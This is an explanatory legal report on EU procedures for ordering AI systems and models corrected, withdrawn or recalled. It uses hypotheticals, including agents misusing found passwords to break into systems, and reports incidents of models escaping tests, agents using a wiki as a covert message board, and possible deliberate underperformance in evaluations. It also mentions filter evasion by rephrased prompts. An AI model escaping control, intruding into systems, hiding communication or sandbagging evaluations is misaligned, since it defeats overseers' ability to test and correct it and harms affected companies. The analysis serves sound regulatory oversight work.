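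The firm has not broken the law merely because its editor can produce such images. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes two cases in which a provider breaks the ban. In the first, the provider intends the system to make the images. In the second, the images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Only the second case can apply to a general photo editor.

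The firm will probably point to its terms of use, which forbid nude images. William Fry thinks a provider that relied on contractual terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate. The recitals of the European Union's Digital Omnibus mention stronger measures, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the recitals, providers should also account for foreseeable attempts to get around those measures. If a pupil can get past the editor's filter by asking for "a beach photo", the firm has a weak defence.

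The pupils use the editor privately, so they are not deployers and the Act's ban on use does not apply to them, though criminal law might. The authority therefore has to deal with the firm.

### From a complaint to a finding

The procedure in Article 79 of the AI Act begins when an authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A school's complaint with examples should be enough. The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act, paying particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups such as children. If it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, it must also involve the national bodies that protect those rights.

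Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation, and how long it takes will depend heavily on the kind of breach. Officials can subscribe to the photo editor under a cover identity, upload a picture and check the result, which might take an afternoon. Evaluating the bank's credit agent could take months, because they would have to connect a fall in approvals for women to a specific failure to meet the high-risk requirements.

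Testing the photo editor carries a legal risk, because officials who check whether it generates child sexual abuse material may generate some themselves. The ban has an exception where national law provides a defence, and the Omnibus's recitals give criminal investigations and tests of a system's compliance as examples. An authority should confirm that its country recognises such a defence before it starts testing. To test the editor on images of adults, officials can use a photograph of a colleague who volunteers. The colleague's consent makes the resulting image lawful, but the test still shows whether the editor checks for consent.

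The Market Surveillance Regulation also lets the authority demand information about who owns a website, who else distributes the product and which other products share its technical characteristics. The authority can use any document, statement or intelligence as evidence, whatever its format. These powers are useful against evasive companies such as sellers of undressing apps, which may hide behind anonymous websites and offer the same software under several names.

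Article 74 of the AI Act adapts these powers to software. It lets authorities carry out inspections and obtain samples remotely, and gives them access to the training data of high-risk systems. They can also see a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The photo editor is not high-risk, so the authority has to rely on its general power to demand technical documents and access to embedded software. The narrower access matters little here, since the editor's output is the main evidence.

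Article 74 also determines which national body is in charge. For a credit agent that a bank uses in lending, it is normally the financial supervisor. For AI in products such as medical devices, it is normally the body that already supervises those products. That body follows the procedures in the product law instead of Articles 79 to 83 if those procedures offer equivalent protection.

### The order

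If the authority finds that the editor breaks the Act, it must "without undue delay" require the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the editor. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed 15 working days and may have to be shorter under other product laws. It can also choose a shorter deadline itself, since two days may be enough to switch off one feature of an online service.

Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation normally requires the authority to give the firm at least 10 working days to present its case before issuing the order. The authority can issue the order first if the need to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the law is too urgent to allow this. It must then hear the firm as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

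If the Danish authority finishes its evaluation on Monday 11 January 2027, the firm would have until 25 January to respond under the ordinary procedure, and an order issued the next day could give it until 16 February to comply. Under the exception, the authority could issue the order on 11 January and set a deadline of 13 January. Continued use of the editor against schoolchildren is a strong ground for urgency. The exception removes only the prior hearing, so the authority must still complete its evaluation and find a breach before it can order anything under Article 79.

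The order must also be proportionate to the harm. A reliable block on nude images would end the breach without affecting the editor's many lawful uses, such as brightening a holiday photo. If the firm cannot build such a block by the deadline, it would have to disable the feature or take the whole editor offline until it can.

Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation also lets an authority narrow an order. If a product is dangerous only in certain conditions or to certain users, the authority can set conditions for selling it or require warnings to its users. The hospital's purchasing agent, for example, does harm where a customer lets it pay without a second signature. If the authority had grounds to act, it could forbid the software firm to supply the agent without that control, and customers who already require a second signature would notice no difference. The order would still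 govern how the firm supplies its product, and it would not name the one agent instance that is cancelling dialysis orders.

A company that receives an order must take corrective action on every copy of the system it has made available in the EU. If the Belgian firm obeys the Danish authority, its corrective action will therefore also protect schoolchildren in France and Poland.

### If the firm ignores the order

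If the firm misses the deadline, the authority must take provisional measures. It can choose which ones are appropriate, including a ban on supplying the editor, a withdrawal or a recall. The measures apply only to its national market, and it must promptly notify the Commission and the other member states.

Banning a product does not by itself take its website offline. The authority can have internet service companies restrict access to the site, but only as a last resort. It must first require the removal of online content that refers to the product, such as an advertisement or a listing, or the display of a warning. That step gives the operator of an undressing site time to move to another web address.

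Early evidence suggests that authorities will have to act against many sites. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The sites had done little voluntarily, but one day is too short to judge the authorities. The same report quotes Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness, who wants oversight to extend to app stores, platforms and payment services. This might work better against anonymous sellers, who can ignore a Danish order more easily than a payment company can.

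The Commission took a step in that direction on the same day under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they stop undressing apps from spreading and keep users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. These requests do not require the companies to remove any apps, though a company that expects further questions may remove some voluntarily.

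The Danish authority could also ask a Belgian authority for help, but in early December 2026 Belgium had not appointed one under the AI Act. The Market Surveillance Regulation gives an authority 30 days to answer another's request for information and requires it to act "without delay" on a justified request for enforcement. The authority receiving the request can refuse if complying would substantially impair its own work, which an understaffed authority could easily claim.

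The firm also risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. A fine that large could persuade an established company to comply, but it is a weaker threat to a seller with no assets in Europe.

### Objections from other countries

The authority's notice to the Commission and the other states must identify the system, its origin and its supply chain. It must describe the breach, the risk, and the nature and duration of the measures, and include the firm's arguments. The authority must indicate whether the cause of the breach is a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a flaw in the technical standards or a breach of the transparency rules. Other authorities then report any measures of their own and any objections.

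Other national authorities and the Commission have three months to object to the measure, or 30 days if the breach is a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, Article 79 deems the measure justified, and authorities across the EU must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply on their own markets. The article does not suspend the original measure while the others decide whether to object.

If another authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission must consult the authority and the firm and then decide. Article 81, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives it six months, or 60 days for prohibited practices. These periods run from the original notice, so a late objection leaves the Commission less time. Suppose Denmark notifies its ban on the photo editor on 14 January 2027:

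| | Prohibited practice, such as the photo editor | Other breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Last day for objections | 13 February 2027 | 14 April 2027 |
| Commission's decision, if there is an objection | By 15 March 2027 | By 14 July 2027 |

If the Commission finds the Danish measure justified, every member state must restrict the editor. If not, Denmark must withdraw the measure. If the fault comes from a technical standard the firm followed, the Commission must also start the procedure for defective standards, since other companies may have built the same fault into their products.

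This review protects the single market from a country that invents a safety problem to keep out a foreign competitor. It also leaves people exposed to the system in countries that wait for the outcome. A Spanish authority can act against the editor at once if it has its own evidence, but Article 79 does not require it to follow Denmark until the objection period has ended or the Commission has decided.

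### The route for serious risks

Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the possible ground for acting against the purchasing agent, is more direct than Article 79 because the authority does not have to find a breach first. Once an assessment of the hazard and its likelihood shows a serious risk, the authority must prohibit the product's supply or, if nothing else would work, have it withdrawn or recalled.

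Under Article 20, the authority must immediately notify the Commission through the EU's rapid alert system if the risk or the measure has effects beyond the country's borders. This applies even if the authority only intends to act and has not yet done so. It must also report any voluntary measures the company has taken, so that other countries can learn about a dangerous system even if its provider has quietly fixed it in one market. The company keeps its right to a hearing, with the same exception for urgency.

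It is unclear whether the AI Act's own procedures displace this route. Article 73 of the Act suggests that they don't displace it entirely, because it requires authorities to take measures under Article 19 after a report of a serious incident. That supports using Article 19 against high-risk systems, but it doesn't settle the matter for other systems, whose providers have no duty to report under Article 73. For the photo editor, the authority could also cite the Omnibus, which describes systems that make non-consensual intimate images as a "severe risk" to health, safety and fundamental rights.

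### Misclassified, compliant or undocumented systems

Articles 80, 82 and 83 of the AI Act deal with narrower problems, and they will matter mainly once the high-risk rules apply.

Article 80 covers a provider that has wrongly declared an Annex III system not to be high-risk. Suppose in 2028 a firm sells a hiring agent that ranks applicants by personality, and claims the agent only performs a narrow clerical task. The claim should fail, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The authority evaluates the classification and, if it is wrong, requires the firm to bring the agent into compliance and take corrective action within a set period. If the firm does not act, the authority takes the provisional measures in Article 79. The authority can also fine a firm that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

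Article 82 applies when an authority has evaluated a high-risk system under Article 79 and found that it complies but is dangerous anyway. An AI system that prioritises emergency calls might meet every requirement and still rank stroke patients too low because their speech is slurred. The authority must consult the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and then require the company to remove the risk. Unlike Article 79, Article 82 also covers risks to "other aspects of public interest protection". The Commission reviews every measure under this article, even if no country objects, and has no fixed deadline.

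Article 83 covers formal defects in high-risk systems, such as a missing CE marking, a missing entry in the EU database or technical documents that the provider cannot produce. The authority first requires the provider to correct the defect. If the defect persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

| Route | What the authority has to establish | Systems covered | Commission's role |
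|---|---|---|---|
| Article 79 | A risk and a breach of the Act | AI systems under the Act | Decides if there is an objection |
| Article 80 | A wrong classification | Annex III systems declared not high-risk | Same as Article 79 if the provider fails to act |
| Article 82 | A risk despite compliance | High-risk systems | Reviews every measure |
| Article 83 | A formal defect | High-risk systems | No review in the article |
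| Article 19 of the Market Surveillance Regulation | A serious risk | Products under EU harmonised rules, arguably including all AI systems | Receives immediate notice |

### Which route to choose

For the photo editor, the official should use Article 79, omit the prior hearing and set a deadline of a few days. The breach is easy to demonstrate, and the shorter periods for prohibited practices mean that other countries must soon follow. The order could cite Article 19 as a second ground, so that if a court later rejected the finding on safeguards, the authority could still argue that the editor presented a serious risk. Each ground would need its own reasons, since the company is entitled to know the exact basis for the order.

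Article 79 is also the best starting point for the credit agent. The official does not have to decide first whether the agent breaks the Act, because the same evaluation can lead to an Article 79 order if it does and to Article 82 if it does not. Calling the bank promptly may stop the refusals sooner than using either article, since the bank already has a duty to suspend the agent. If the official starts with Article 80 or 83 because a wrong label or a missing document is easier to prove, the provider may spend weeks correcting its paperwork while the agent keeps refusing women. Those articles are better used alongside Article 79, or when nobody is in danger.

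Unless the purchasing agent breaks the Act's transparency rules, the official is left with Article 19 and the legal doubt that comes with it.

### Who can issue an order today

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025. By June 2026, only eight had done so, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. In early December, UA.News, citing Politico, reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. That leaves thirteen of the 27 member states with a permanent authority.

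A national authority may need more than designation to enforce the AI Act. Berdaï, a Luxembourg regulator, told Tech Policy Press that until national laws pass, "we are not competent to enforce the AI Act". Berdaï named Italy and Denmark among the few countries whose laws already allowed them to enforce the ban on intimate images. In Belgium, the telecoms regulator BIPT will probably have the central role. The government has set aside money for it, but in early December parliament had not yet set a date to vote on the law, The Brussels Times reports.

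These gaps also weaken the procedure outside the countries that have them. If the Danish measure against the photo editor becomes binding across the EU, Austria has to restrict the editor too, but it has no authority to do so. People there may have to rely on the courts, where the Commission says individuals and organisations can enforce the ban directly, according to The Brussels Times. Victims would then bear the cost and effort of a case that a public authority should bring.

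Eighty-one members of the European Parliament have asked for enforcement that does not wait for complaints, according to *EU verbietet Nacktbild-Apps* (2026) on the Austrian news site 5min.at. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against governments that fail to appoint an authority, but UA.News reports only that the Commission has sent them "high-level political letters".

The AI Office was adding 38 people in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026), but there seems to be no comparable count for the national authorities. Their staffing needs will differ, since a handful of investigators could test undressing apps, but evaluating a credit agent requires people who understand both statistics and lending.

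It is unclear whether any national authority has ordered an AI system withdrawn or recalled under the Act. Press coverage of the ban's first days mentions no such order. Even a well-prepared authority would have needed time to evaluate a system, so an order may come later.

### Contesting an order

An order must state its exact grounds. The authority must send it to the company without delay and explain which remedies national law offers and how long the company has to use them. The EU rules do not create a common appeal procedure, so the company that sells the photo editor would normally challenge the Danish order in Denmark. Danish law would determine the deadline and whether the order stays in force during the appeal.

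The firm could argue that its safeguards were adequate, or that the officials produced nude images only by tricks that no ordinary user would try. It could also accept the breach but object to the remedy, for example if the authority shut down the whole editor when blocking one feature would have sufficed. If the authority skipped the hearing, the firm could dispute that the case was urgent. A complaint that sat unread for six weeks would support that argument.

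In some countries, a company's strongest argument against an order will be that the authority had no power to issue it. A company could argue this without discussing its product if the authority was only appointed temporarily, or if the national law giving it powers is still in parliament. Governments could remove this defence by passing the missing laws before their authorities bring the first cases.

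The firm can also defend itself at EU level. The notice to the other states includes its arguments, and the Commission has to consult it if there is an objection. If nobody objects, the measure becomes "justified", but the firm keeps its procedural rights and can continue its appeal in Denmark. If the Commission upholds the measure, the firm might challenge that decision before the EU's General Court, but it would normally have to show that the decision concerns it directly and individually.

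A successful appeal may come too late for a small company whose customers have left. Article 81 requires a country to withdraw an unjustified measure but does not provide for compensation, so the company would have to seek damages under other rules. The authority therefore has good reason to prefer the narrowest effective order, especially when it acts before hearing the company.

### Returning to the market

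Neither Article 79 nor the Market Surveillance Regulation sets out a procedure for returning a system to the market. They don't specify who must test a corrected system, what evidence is enough or how quickly the authority must answer. They do imply that measures can end, because the authority must tell the other member states how long its measure will last and, under the rapid alert procedure, must inform the Commission when it changes or withdraws one.

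The authority can fill this gap in the order. It could allow the photo editor back on the market once the firm has installed a block on nude images, passed a test with prompts that officials choose, and kept a record of attempts to defeat the block. The firm would then know what to fix, and a court could check whether a refusal was reasonable. Without such conditions, the firm would have to submit a new version, ask the authority to lift the measure, and go to court if the authority refused or did not reply.

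If the correction substantially modifies a high-risk system such as the credit agent, the provider must put it through a new conformity assessment before selling it again. Under the Omnibus, older high-risk systems are exempt from the new requirements only while their design stays essentially the same. A provider ordered to remove a prohibited feature from an old hiring agent might therefore have to make the redesigned version meet all the high-risk rules. That would make the agent safer, but it also gives the provider a reason to resist the correction or choose the smallest one it can defend.

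Other countries may have imposed their own restrictions in the meantime. The Act does not provide for these to lapse when Denmark lifts its measure, so the firm may have to ask each authority separately to lift them. A dishonest seller can return to the market more easily by renaming the site and relaunching the same software. The authority can demand information about products with the same technical characteristics, but it has to find the seller first.

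## How the European Commission can restrict or recall a model

The Danish authority can order the Belgian firm to correct its photo editor, but it cannot order the maker of the underlying image model to correct the model itself. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the European Commission enforces the duties of general-purpose model providers, which it does through the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a problem with a model can ask the Commission to intervene. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the amendments reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu show that the Digital Omnibus did not change them.

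Suppose that in February 2027 a company updates a model with systemic risk that dozens of software firms have used to build office agents. After the update, some agents start using passwords they find in customers' files to get into other companies' systems. Correcting each agent separately would take many orders in many countries, so the Commission would want to act on the model itself.

### From an alert to an evaluation

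The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Suspicion is a low threshold, and a few similar break-ins in different countries might meet it. An alert does not oblige the Commission to use its powers, and the Commission can also use them without one.

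Software firms that build on a model can also complain. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. In the example, these firms hold the best early evidence because their logs show when the agents' behaviour changed. But they may hesitate to complain. Uuk (2026) warns in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that a model company could retaliate with worse access, higher prices or termination. Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final rules protect business secrets and "other confidential information" but do not mention complainants.

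The Commission's next step is usually to request documents and information under Article 91. It needs only to show that the information is necessary to assess whether the company complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can explain itself informally.

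Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground does not require an unsatisfactory answer to an information request first, so it suits the case of agents that are breaking into companies now.

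*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets evaluators ask a company for access to its model through a programming interface, as well as for the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it. They can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and can ask for every level of access the company gives its own employees. The company may also have to switch off logs that would show it what the evaluators are testing.

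This access matters because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Uuk cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its set-up could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance. In the February example, evaluators with access to the weights could compare the versions before and after the update. Uuk also wanted the rules to guarantee access to a version of the model without its safety mitigations, to show what it can do when they fail. The final text does not mention such a version, but arguably covers it by giving the Commission access to all elements it needs for the evaluation.

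Businesses objected that the access was too broad. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the Dutch association AI & Partners called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" because it would vary with each company's internal rules. The Commission kept employee-level access but added a requirement that access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. AI & Partners also complained that companies could not contest the terms before complying, and the final regulation adds no procedure for doing so. A company can ask for more time or challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a challenge does not normally suspend the decision.

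### Requesting a restriction, withdrawal or recall

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from a model provider where they are "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

| Step | What the Commission or the panel needs | Chance for the company to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model meets the criteria for systemic risk | None at this stage |
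| Information request (Article 91) | Information necessary to assess compliance | Structured dialogue, if the AI Office offers it |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a need to investigate systemic risk | Structured dialogue, if offered |
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | Necessity | Structured dialogue, if offered, and a hearing |
| Measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | A serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk after an evaluation | The same, and the company can offer binding commitments |
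| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Necessity, with no separate threshold | Structured dialogue, if offered, and a hearing |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |

The Commission must evaluate a model before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, even though a recall is more drastic. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because a recall must be proportionate and affects every product built on the model. Without an evaluation, the Commission would also struggle to explain why a milder measure would not have worked.

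Article 93 has another gap. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It does not have the same direct power over Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and incident reporting. If a company concealed an incident, the Commission could fine it, or evaluate the model and request measures to reduce the risk.

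A structured dialogue may be the quickest way to stop the February break-ins. The company could offer to restore the previous version within a day and to prevent the model from using passwords it is not authorised to use. The Commission could make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. However, the company may offer only the minimum it thinks the Commission will accept. If it breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

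### Interim measures

The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures, but the implementing regulation does. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

Under Article 5(3) of the regulation, the Commission can order interim measures against a model provider before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. These can include keeping the model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

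This test does not require a completed evaluation, so the Commission could act on the software firms' logs and the company's own risk assessment. If the company had released the update without assessing whether agents would misuse passwords, that would probably be enough evidence of a breach of Article 55. But if the company had assessed the risk carefully and the agents broke in anyway, the Commission might have no infringement to cite, even though the model was dangerous. A national authority would face a similar difficulty with an office agent that complied with the rules.

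Uuk asked for the draft to state explicitly that interim measures can apply to models already on the market. He also wanted the Commission to be able to order them after opening proceedings as well, and called the existing limit "an arbitrary constraint". The Commission made neither change.

The first omission may not matter much. The list of measures begins with "including", so it is not exhaustive, and a company that sells access to a model arguably makes it available again every day. The second omission is a bigger problem. If the February break-ins began while the Commission was already pursuing a fine against the company, Article 5(3) as worded would not apply. The Commission could still request a restriction under Article 93, which does not depend on when proceedings open, but it could not rely on the express test for urgent cases. It can reduce this problem by ordering interim measures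 before it opens proceedings.

A company could also challenge the power itself. The regulation is based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings over fines. The company could argue that procedural rules cannot create a new power to take a model off the market. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already contains that power and that the regulation only specifies how to use it in an emergency. That answer is reasonable, but no court has tested it. The regulation also sets no maximum duration or review date for an interim measure, and a court might expect the Commission to include both in its decision.

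### The company's rights and the fines

Before the Commission imposes a measure, Article 94 gives the model provider the same hearing rights as the Belgian firm, including at least 10 working days to respond unless the case is urgent. The procedure for fines is longer, and the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, up from 14 in the draft that PPC Land described. The reply cannot exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets redacted, but normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file in full.

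The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act, ignoring or misleading an information request, refusing access to the model, or disregarding a measure under Article 93. It has five years from the breach to do so. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

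A fine punishes a company for leaving a dangerous model online, but may come long after the harm. Uuk therefore asked the Commission to clarify its use of periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies. He pointed out that the Act and the draft mentioned such penalties for model providers but didn't give the grounds, procedure or maximum amounts. The final regulation still mentions them only in its rules on time limits.

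The Commission also lacks a technical way to enforce a recall. National authorities can have a website restricted, but the Act gives the Commission no equivalent power over model providers, so a recall depends on the provider switching the model off.

### The AI Office's stronger powers over systems

If one company made both the model and the agent, the AI Office can use the separate powers over AI systems that the Omnibus added. The amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, gives the Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems, including the power to order them corrected, withdrawn or recalled. The Office must notify a country's authority before restricting, withdrawing or recalling a system there.

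These powers are in some ways stronger than the powers over models. AI Office inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, which would help preserve an agent's memory and instructions before engineers can change them.

To make a company comply, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, whereas the regulation on models does not require the Commission to publish anything. Uuk had asked for summaries of the Commission's evaluations.

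An official who can act against either a model or a system built on it should usually begin with the system. If the model company sold its own purchasing agent and only that agent was misusing passwords, the AI Office could have the agent disabled without affecting the software firms that use the same model for translation. Acting against the model would make more sense if agents from many firms had the same fault.

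These powers over systems have their own implementing regulation, which was still a draft in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports the draft's rules on access to files and time limits for penalties. The institute asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for deadlines that treat the parties equally. The AI Office can act urgently without waiting for this regulation, because the amended Act already applies the Market Surveillance Regulation's hearing rule, including its exception for urgent cases.

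### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

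Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company may decline a simple request and must reply only to a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. According to Mondaq, a model provider that ignores a request can be fined the full €15 million or 3% of turnover, so treating a request as optional because of its title would be a serious risk.

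In September, the Commission began speaking publicly about recalls. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the background. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission told Reuters that OpenAI had filed an incident report. On 11 September, researchers published an account of an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages.

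That same day, a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents. According to AFP's report, quoted by Cornelißen, he said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He announced no measures against any company. He also declined to say when OpenAI's incident report had arrived. Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay".

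Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, then called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. She mentioned losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Punto Informatico does not mention a formal alert under Article 90.

Press reports in October described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. A Commission official, quoted by Punto Informatico, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers dispute that the Act would apply in that case, because it excludes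 testing before release.

The official's answer relies on where the harm occurs, but the exclusion depends on whether the model is already on the market. The Commission may have a better argument in the Hugging Face case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the models that escaped was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the exclusion for testing before release would not clearly apply, even though the break-in happened during a test. The Commission would have a weaker case over a model that OpenAI had never released.

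On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

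Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always information requests and that the Commission could also open investigations. That suggests the "investigation" in the October headlines consisted of questions, and that no proceedings over fines had begun by then. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of the Commission evaluating a model under Article 92 or requesting a measure under Article 93.

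### Recalling a model that runs on its maker's computers

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, so the Commission would have to specify what it wants the company to do. Many customers never have a copy of the model, because their software sends text to the model company's computers and receives an answer. To recall the model, the company would stop answering requests from customers in the EU and tell any cloud companies that resell access to do the same. This could take minutes once the company decides to comply.

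A company that has published its model's weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can remove the files from its website and change the licence for future users, but people who already have the weights can keep running them.

A recall could also fail to stop an agent outside the EU. The Commission's power concerns the EU market, so the company could keep serving customers in America, and an agent there could still break into a server in Paris. The company could also keep running the model internally, so recalling OpenAI's models from the EU market would not in itself have ended the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A request to reduce the risk would be more useful for an escape during testing, since it could require a more secure test environment.

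The Commission would also have to define the model precisely. A company may run several versions at once, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. A company could also replace a recalled version with a slightly altered one under a new name, so an order should cover later versions that share the dangerous behaviour. It should also describe the test that a corrected version must pass before it returns to the market.

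Much of the harm from a recall would fall on other companies. In the February example, if the purchasing agent ran on the model, a recall would stop it at every hospital, including those where it had never misused a password. The software firm might not have a replacement ready, and Article 94 gives hearing rights to the model company, not to the firms that depend on it. Uuk asked the Commission to let affected firms and independent researchers submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation gives a formal say only to a firm whose complaint started the case, and only before the Commission closes it.

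Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and cites US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 to show how quickly access can disappear. He advises developers to make the model changeable in their software's settings and to rehearse using a second supplier. This is good advice for a customer service agent, but it would be harder to follow for a credit agent under the high-risk rules, because a new model could change whom the agent approves and the provider might have to do a new conformity assessment.

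The Commission can reduce the damage by restricting a model instead of recalling it. In the February example, it could request that the company stop the model from operating other software but still let it write and translate text. That would end the break-ins, and many products would keep working. The purchasing agent would not, so hospitals would need enough notice to finish open orders by hand, though the danger might be too great to wait.

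### Whether the Commission's tools suffice

Regnier answered doubts about the Commission's powers by saying that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The Commission can demand information, examine a model's weights and request its recall. The Commission's critics worry more about whether it will know enough, and go far enough, to use these powers than about any power it lacks.

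Virkkunen has conceded part of their case. She told ECO that companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission cannot order interim measures against a model that nobody has connected to the harm.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. It can bring in outside experts, and the Omnibus entitles the AI Office to adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. Thirty-six specialists could examine one model closely, but they would struggle to evaluate several companies' models during the same emergency.

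In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy and safety, urge EU leaders to support enforcement beyond information requests. They want the Commission to be ready to evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and call for more capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

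The Commission has some reason to begin with questions, since a recall based on a mistaken account of an incident could disrupt thousands of businesses and fail in court. But it can evaluate one model before it has a complete history of every incident. It could start with a model that has already escaped a test and is on sale in the EU, and use its access to that model to check the company's answers.

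## Emergency orders and halting powers under other laws

On 12 June 2026, three months before the Commission began speaking publicly about recalls, the US government placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from every customer that evening. Officials had to use a law written for other purposes because, as Perez points out, Congress has not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI. Other authorities have used data protection law and vehicle permits in the same way, and a few countries have statutes that expressly let officials halt a running AI service.

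### The letter of 12 June

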